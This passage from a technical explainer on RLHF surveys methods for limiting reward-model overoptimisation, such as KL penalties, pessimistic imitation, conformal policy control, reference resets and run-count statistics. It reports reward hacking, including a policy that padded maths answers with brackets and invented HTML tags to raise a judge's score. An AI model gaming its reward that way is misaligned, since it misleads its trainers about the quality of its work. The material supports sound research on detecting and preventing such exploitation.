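| Candidate 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Candidate 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | – |
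| Candidate 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | – |
| Bayesian imitator | – | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | – | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Candidate 3 does not qualify, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1.0. A policy that always takes action C is 2.1 nats from the Bayesian imitator. It is infinitely far from the pessimistic imitator, because candidate 1 assigns C zero probability.

If the true demonstrator is among the plausible candidates, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the demonstrator, so any upper limit on divergence from the imitator also applies to divergence from the demonstrator. If the true demonstrator is one of the initial candidates and α is small enough, it stays among the plausible candidates with high probability.

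This protection requires people to be available when the system asks. The theory guarantees that the cubes of the probabilities of asking, summed over all steps, have a finite total, so requests become rare. A probability of 1/√t at step t would meet this condition. After 10,000 steps, the system would have asked about 200 times and would still be asking 1% of the time. If the system isn't allowed to ask, it must sometimes refuse to act, because the limit may allow no action.

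Nobody has found a practical way to build the pessimistic imitator for a large language model. An ensemble of imitators is an obvious approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. Imitators built from one pretrained network may share blind spots too. A limit that keeps behaviour close to what people would do may also prevent a system from doing much better than people.

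### A reference policy with too little variance

The reference policy can also restrain the trained policy too tightly in states where the reference policy itself acts poorly. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policies imitate a few expert demonstrations. In each state, the reference policy is a normal distribution over actions, and a neural network predicts its mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. In states the expert never visited, σ₀ collapsed towards zero when it should have grown, so the reference policy concentrated its probability around a poor action.

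If the trained policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its KL divergence from the reference policy is

ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the policy's mean action differs from the reference policy's by 0.5. The divergence is 1.6 nats when σ₀ is 0.5, 12.5 nats when σ₀ is 0.1, and about 1,300 nats when σ₀ is 0.01. A penalty this large can overwhelm the reward and pull the policy towards the poor action. The penalty's gradient grows as 1/σ₀², which also makes training unstable.

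The group replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, whose variance grows away from the demonstrations. They then trained policies to open a door with a simulated hand, using the same mean action for every reference policy and changing only the variance. Success reached nearly 100% with the Gaussian process and at most 20% with neural networks, including ensembles and networks with dropout. All the neural network variances had a floor of about 0.01, which stops the divergence from growing extremely large, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards the wrong action. Training was slower with the Gaussian process. On another task with 15,000 data points, each round took 46.5 seconds instead of 12.0.

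This remedy widens the reference policy in unfamiliar states, which weakens the KL penalty there. It helped because the simulator gave the true reward, so the policy could try new actions and learn which ones worked. With a fixed reward model, the same change would give the policy the most freedom where the reward is least reliable. The reference policy's extra variance would also resemble the open-mindedness that Cohen's group shows a policy can exploit.

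### Choosing what to do when uncertainty is high

Suppose a gas turbine starts to vibrate in a way that appears nowhere in its records. The old controller, which is the reference policy, would raise the load 80% of the time and lower it 20% of the time. Raising the load damages the turbine and has a true reward of −10, while lowering it loses a little output and has a true reward of −1. The learned reward is 1 for raising the load and 0 for lowering it, with variances of 9 and 1. The table compares four responses, using assumed penalties for shutting down and waiting.

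| Response to uncertainty | Average true reward | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the reference policy | −8.2 | The old controller is poor in this situation |
| Move away from the uncertain action | −2.5 | −10.0 if the two variances are swapped |
| Shut down | −3 | −30 if a hospital depends on the power |
| Idle and ask an engineer | −2 | About −8 if the turbine must run as usual while it waits |

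SPIBB stays at the reference policy when it has no data on an action, and a covariance-weighted trust region with a small radius does nearly the same. This adds no new risk but keeps the reference policy's existing risk, so it is safe when the reference policy is at least acceptable in the new situation.

An uncertainty penalty moves the policy away from uncertain actions. In the second row, where λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the probability of raising the load falls from 80% to 17%. This works because the uncertain action happens to be the harmful one. If the variances were swapped, the policy would raise the load almost every time and do worse than the old controller. Moving away from an uncertain action is safe only if the system has correctly identified a better alternative.

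Stopping is safe if doing nothing does little harm. A chatbot can usually decline to answer, although this may be dangerous for someone who needs emergency instructions. The system must also be able to stop. MOReL ends simulated runs when they reach unfamiliar states, which teaches the policy to avoid those states but does not give it a safe action if it enters one after deployment.

Asking is safest when a competent person can respond in time and the system has a harmless way to wait. The pessimistic imitator might not ask in the turbine example. It asks when it is uncertain what the demonstrator would do, and every plausible model of the demonstrator might predict that the old controller would raise the load. To catch such cases, the system would need a separate estimate of whether the action is good.

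Stopping and asking also require the uncertainty estimate to run after deployment. The reward model and its uncertainty estimate are normally used only during training, and the finished policy answers new prompts without them.

During training, asking a person means collecting new comparisons. Afrin and Shihab cite an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing the responses on which the ensemble disagreed most did no better than choosing at random. Selection by disagreement also misses errors that all members share. Checking some cases regardless of the estimated uncertainty can catch these errors. When Rentschler and Roberts showed a single evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the training prompts, accuracy fell only slightly late in training, and with 10% it remained stable. A few checks may have a large effect here because the reward is a log probability. Raising the evaluator's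 confidence from 90% to 99% adds only 0.1 to the reward, while a confident "No" on a checked answer can subtract 9 or more.

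## Choosing the size of the limit and testing whether it worked

An estimate of the reward covariance determines which movements to penalize most, but not how much movement to allow in total. Engineers still have to choose a radius, a KL coefficient β or an uncertainty coefficient λ. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) observes that they usually choose these values by trial and error, although their aim is to control the risk of a bad outcome.

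### From a confidence level to a radius

The radius of a covariance-weighted trust region is measured in points of reward, so engineers can calculate it from a confidence level and a permitted loss. Suppose they want 95% confidence that the policy loses at most 0.1 points of true reward. In the three-response example, the best step of radius s has an estimated gain of 0.64s with a standard deviation of s. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean only 5% of the time, so the true gain should be at least 0.64s − 1.645s, or about −s, and a radius of about 0.10 meets the requirement.

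This calculation assumes that the direction of the step is fixed in advance, but training chooses it using the same estimated rewards, and so tends to move towards responses whose rewards are overestimated. A bound that covers every direction at once replaces 1.645 with √5.99 = 2.45, where 5.99 is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. This shrinks the radius to 0.055. With 16 responses, the multiplier would be 5.0.

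Engineers must permit some loss for the bound to limit the step size, because the estimated gain and its uncertainty are both proportional to s. With no permitted loss, the bound either forbids every step or allows any step. The result also assumes that Σ is correct and that the errors are centred on zero. Bounds that assume less tend to be very loose, like SPIBB's, which required tens of millions of visits per action.

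### Guarantees from held-out data

Prinster's group avoids modelling the reward error. Their method starts from a safe policy whose responses people have already checked for a particular harm, such as false claims in medical answers. It estimates a new policy's rate of harm by weighting each checked response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe one. The method caps this ratio, raises the cap from a cautious starting value, and stops before the estimated harm plus a safety margin exceeds the chosen tolerance. It does this because choosing the least cautious policy that looks safe on the estimate would favour policies whose estimates are too low by luck. After deployment, the system draws candidate responses and rejects some so that the rest follow the capped policy.

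If no response becomes more than five times as likely as under the safe policy, a 2% rate of harm can rise to at most 10%, and the KL divergence is at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats. The checked responses may justify a higher cap if the new policy mostly favours harmless ones. The guarantee covers the harm that people checked for, not the reward, and it holds for finite samples if the environment stays the same. A cap on ratios is restrictive for long responses, because making each of 100 tokens 10% more likely makes the whole response about 14,000 times as likely.

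Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, test the finished policy instead. They train a cost model on comparisons of harmfulness, optimise the policy under a deliberately strict limit on the cost, and then calculate an upper bound on its average cost over m held-out prompts:

average cost + t · (standard deviation) / √m

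Here t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the confidence level. If the bound is above the threshold, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and engineers can keep the old model. For example, a policy with an average cost of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 1 would pass a threshold of zero at 95% confidence if tested on 400 prompts (bound −0.02), but fail if tested on 200 (bound +0.02).

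The test uses the cost model's output as the cost, so a policy that exploits errors in the cost model can pass. Running the same test on fresh human judgements would remove that weakness but require a few hundred labels per test. The method also doesn't set the KL limit, so engineers must choose it separately.

### KL targets and reward thresholds

A KL target is easier to apply. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training:

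e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 12, the relative error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At this maximum rate, β takes 35 updates to double. Clipping stops a noisy estimate from changing β abruptly, but a policy that moves quickly can overshoot the target. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward under PPO with an adaptive controller began to fall midway through training, because the policy had moved so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. Adaptive controllers are still used, for example in *ClaHF* (2026), which trains text classifiers with PPO.

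The controller keeps the policy near a chosen distance but doesn't determine what that distance should be. The rule isn't specific to KL divergence, so it could also keep AdvPO's feature distance near a target, which would be measured in points of reward.

A limit can also apply to the learned reward itself. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, define a proxy point as the value of a learned reward beyond which increases make the true evaluation worse. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for matching its intent, and used an average of other text-quality metrics as the true evaluation. Training on each reward alone gave its proxy point, but the best combination of reward values differed from these separate points because the two rewards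 were correlated.

Their most successful method keeps the policy close to the reference while requiring each average reward R_i to equal its threshold θ_i. It maximises

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ_i ξ_i · (R_i − θ_i)

where training adjusts the Lagrange multipliers ξ_i along with the policy. A multiplier rises while its reward is below the threshold and falls when the reward is above it. It can become negative, in which case training pushes the reward back down. This method scored higher than PPO with fixed weights and was more stable when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10% too high or too low gave worse results.

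Finding the thresholds requires the true evaluation, which is expensive in RLHF. When Dai and colleagues used a version of this method as a baseline for BSPO, they chose the threshold from a curve of the gold reward. Moskovitz's group made the search less demanding by doing it within a single run of double length, though it sometimes settled on a combination of thresholds that was only locally best.

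The remaining option is to train with several settings and choose the best on held-out human judgements. This makes no assumptions about the reward model, but the winner's score will be too high. With 400 comparisons per policy, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The best of ten equally good settings would appear almost 4 points better than it is, so the reported win rate should come from new prompts.

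| Method | What engineers choose | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound on the reward | Confidence level and permitted loss | Limited true loss, if the error model is right |
| Conformal policy control | Tolerance for a measured harm | Average harm within the tolerance, in an unchanged environment |
| Chittepu and colleagues' safety test | Confidence level and cost threshold | Average learned cost below the threshold, with the chosen confidence |
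| Adaptive KL controller | KL target | Nothing |
| Lagrange multipliers | Reward thresholds | In idealised settings, convergence of the average over training, not of the final policy |
| Tuning on human judgements | Settings to try | Nothing until a separate final test |

### Retraining or correcting the reward model

The right size also changes during training. As the policy moves, fewer of its responses resemble those in the comparisons, so a limit that was safe at the start may become too loose. New comparisons allow a looser limit. In the earlier example with clarity and legal content, four comparisons on legal content gave a distance of 0.71 points per unit. Another 96 would reduce it to 0.20, so a radius of 0.2 would allow a full unit of movement instead of 0.28. A covariance-weighted limit loosens as comparisons are added, without any change to its radius, whereas engineers would have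 to lower a fixed β by hand.

Ziegler's group collected additional labels throughout training, three-quarters of them by the halfway point. They retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels collected so far. The new labels improved summaries but made no difference when the task was to continue a story in a given style.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ways of organising such rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. Three choices mattered to different degrees:

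- **Data:** training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, ahead of using only the latest round or a sample of fixed size.
- **Reward models:** averaging the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one when they had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, ensembles came close to the result of pooling the data.
- **Starting point:** restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model.

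In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats. After retraining with any of the data strategies, it stayed positive at that distance. The gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

Can engineers correct the reward model without new labels? Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a reward model too simple to represent human preferences exactly will make its best compromise for the responses it was trained on. That compromise is usually wrong for a later policy, even with unlimited data. They therefore retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each pair by

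w = [π(y⁺) · π(y⁻)] / [π_ref(y⁺) · π_ref(y⁻)]

so that pairs the current policy is likely to produce count more. If the policy has made both responses twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much. After each correction, training continues with the current policy as the new reference.

On Reddit summaries with Pythia-1B, this raised the win rate from 62.9% for PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. But the correction may explain only part of the gain. To reduce noise, the group raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which shrinks even a weight of a million to 1.014. In a separate comparison with one run per method, the win rate was 59.6% for PPO, 67.5% for PPO with only the new reference policy, and 71.7% for the full method. About two-thirds of that improvement came without changing the reward model.

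Reweighting also cannot supply information about responses that nobody compared. The group's error bound is proportional to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping the same bound takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

### Resetting the reference policy

Moving the reference policy during training can help even when the reward model stays the same. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training runs for reasoning models in which scores on programming problems suddenly fell, or KL divergence jumped while performance stalled. Resetting the reference policy and the optimiser's state restored stability.

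*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation, using a constructed problem in which the starting policy gives the best response at least one time in six. Ordinary policy gradient training first makes this response extremely rare, even as the average reward rises, and then needs an enormous number of steps to find it again. A KL penalty against the starting policy does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to keep the best response common. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in each round and still reaches the optimum over many rounds.

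Their theory assumes that the reward is the true one. With a learned reward, the limit may need to keep the policy from reaching the optimum. If every round reaches its best policy, the first round gives π_ref · e^(r̂/β), rescaled to add up to one. The second multiplies this by e^(r̂/β) again, so i rounds give the same policy as one round with a coefficient of β/i. In the three-response example, ten rounds at β = 10 lead to the policy for β = 1, and a hundred lead to the policy for β = 0.1, which lowers the average true reward from the original 1.267 to 1.011.

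Real training does not quite follow this formula. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) reset the reference at regular intervals and kept the reward model fixed. On Reddit summaries, the win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia-1B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but did not improve for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For Pythia-1B, lowering β without resets did not match the win rate achieved with resets. They attribute the gains to long training within each round, which they say leads to flatter peaks of the learned reward, where small changes to the policy's weights affect the reward less and the reward model is more accurate.

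The advantage of resets largely disappeared on AlpacaFarm instructions, where the group tuned each method and stopped training early. Resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons at three model sizes, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed reference. Penalising the size of the gradient directly beat both, with 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%.

Each reset removes the limit on total distance from the original data. A reset is easiest to justify when new comparisons cover the current policy's responses, or when held-out judgements confirm that the policy has improved.

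### A fair comparison with a fixed KL penalty

A new method usually has more settings than the baseline, but both should get the same number of tuning runs. If engineers try five values each of β and λ for the new method, they should also give the fixed penalty 25 runs, using more closely spaced values of β and several stopping times. Moskovitz's group gave PPO ten runs to tune its weights because finding the thresholds had also taken ten.

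The baselines should include training without a KL penalty but with a well-chosen stopping time, because Gao's group found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Tests of ensembles also need a fair choice of reward models. Ono and colleagues tested UWO with three smaller reward models, then checked that three full-sized ones did no better.

Gold reward at equal KL divergence shows whether the new method moves the policy in a better direction than the baseline. The highest gold reward during training shows whether the method ever produces a better policy, since it can lead at 5 nats and still peak lower than a fixed penalty does at 10. Gold reward at the end of training is also worth reporting, because real training may run past the peak.

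Repeating a run with a new random seed but the same reward model repeats the reward model's errors. To measure the risk of underperformance, each run needs its own comparisons and its own reward model or ensemble. Ackermann and Noukhovitch's group repeated their whole process, from the first fine-tuning to the choice of settings, three times for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Penalising the gradient clearly did better than resets with the weaker reward models, but resets did slightly better with the strongest one, so a study with a single reward model could have favoured either method.

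### How many runs a comparison needs

Underperformance risk is a proportion, so measuring it takes many runs. To distinguish risks p₁ and p₂ in a two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent runs per method is about

n = [1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p is the average of p₁ and p₂. For risks of 5% and 15%, the bracket is 0.832 + 0.352 = 1.184, and n = 1.40/0.01, or about 140 runs. Distinguishing 5% from 29% takes only 38, but distinguishing 10% from 15% takes nearly 690. The usual three to five seeds say almost nothing about risk. Even if none of five runs fails, the true risk could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

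Training both methods against the same set of reward models reduces the number of runs needed to compare them. Suppose both methods fail on 3% of the reward models, only the new method fails on another 2%, and only the baseline fails on another 12%. The risk of failure is again 5% for the new method and 15% for the baseline, but a paired test needs about 108 reward models, or 108 ensembles, instead of 140 separate runs per method.

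Detecting a mean gain takes far fewer runs than estimating risk. If two methods differ by one standard deviation of the results across runs, 16 runs of each are enough to detect the difference. A study can therefore have enough runs to establish a mean gain but too few to show much about risk, so it should report both with confidence intervals.

Each run also needs enough test prompts. Suppose a policy is truly 0.02 points better than the reference, and the difference on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1. A test on 500 prompts would make the policy look worse than the reference 33% of the time. Adding prompts costs little with a gold model but much more with human judges.

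### Warning signs during and after training

| Sign | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Variance estimates near zero | Too few ensemble members, or members that share their errors | Add a constant to the variances and compare them with errors on fresh comparisons |
| Learned reward rises while gold reward stays flat | The policy is exploiting errors that the uncertainty estimate misses | Stop, and collect comparisons on current responses |
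| Gains vanish at equal KL | The method only made the policy move less | Use a larger β or stop earlier |
| Gradient norm rises late in training | The policy may be climbing a narrow peak in the learned reward | Inspect responses and return to an earlier checkpoint |

When Ackermann and Noukhovitch's group used a small language model to judge answers to school mathematics problems, the gradient norm rose as accuracy began to fall, and the policy filled its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags that raised the judge's score. The group cautions that a wide, flat peak can also be wrong, and the gradient norm would then give no warning. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) decides when to stop training using MOP, a statistic that detects outlying responses. With a standard reward model, stopping on this signal gave better results than a KL penalty, as judged by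 GPT-4.

These signs are most useful alongside direct checks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

A gold reward model is a proxy for human preferences. Coste and colleagues explain that researchers usually make it much larger than the learned reward models, to imitate the gap between human preferences and what a network can represent. That gap may differ with real people, so a method that works against one gold model should be tested with at least one other judge. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama repeated their experiment with GPT-4.1 nano providing both the training labels and the final evaluation, and their method still beat PPO, by 70.4% to 57.0%.

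Human judgements have the same problem in a milder form. Ziegler's group warns against judging a policy with the same labellers who trained its reward model, because this shows only that the policy has learned to please them. Their labellers preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones, although the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. They may have preferred these summaries because they could quickly confirm that a copied sentence was accurate.
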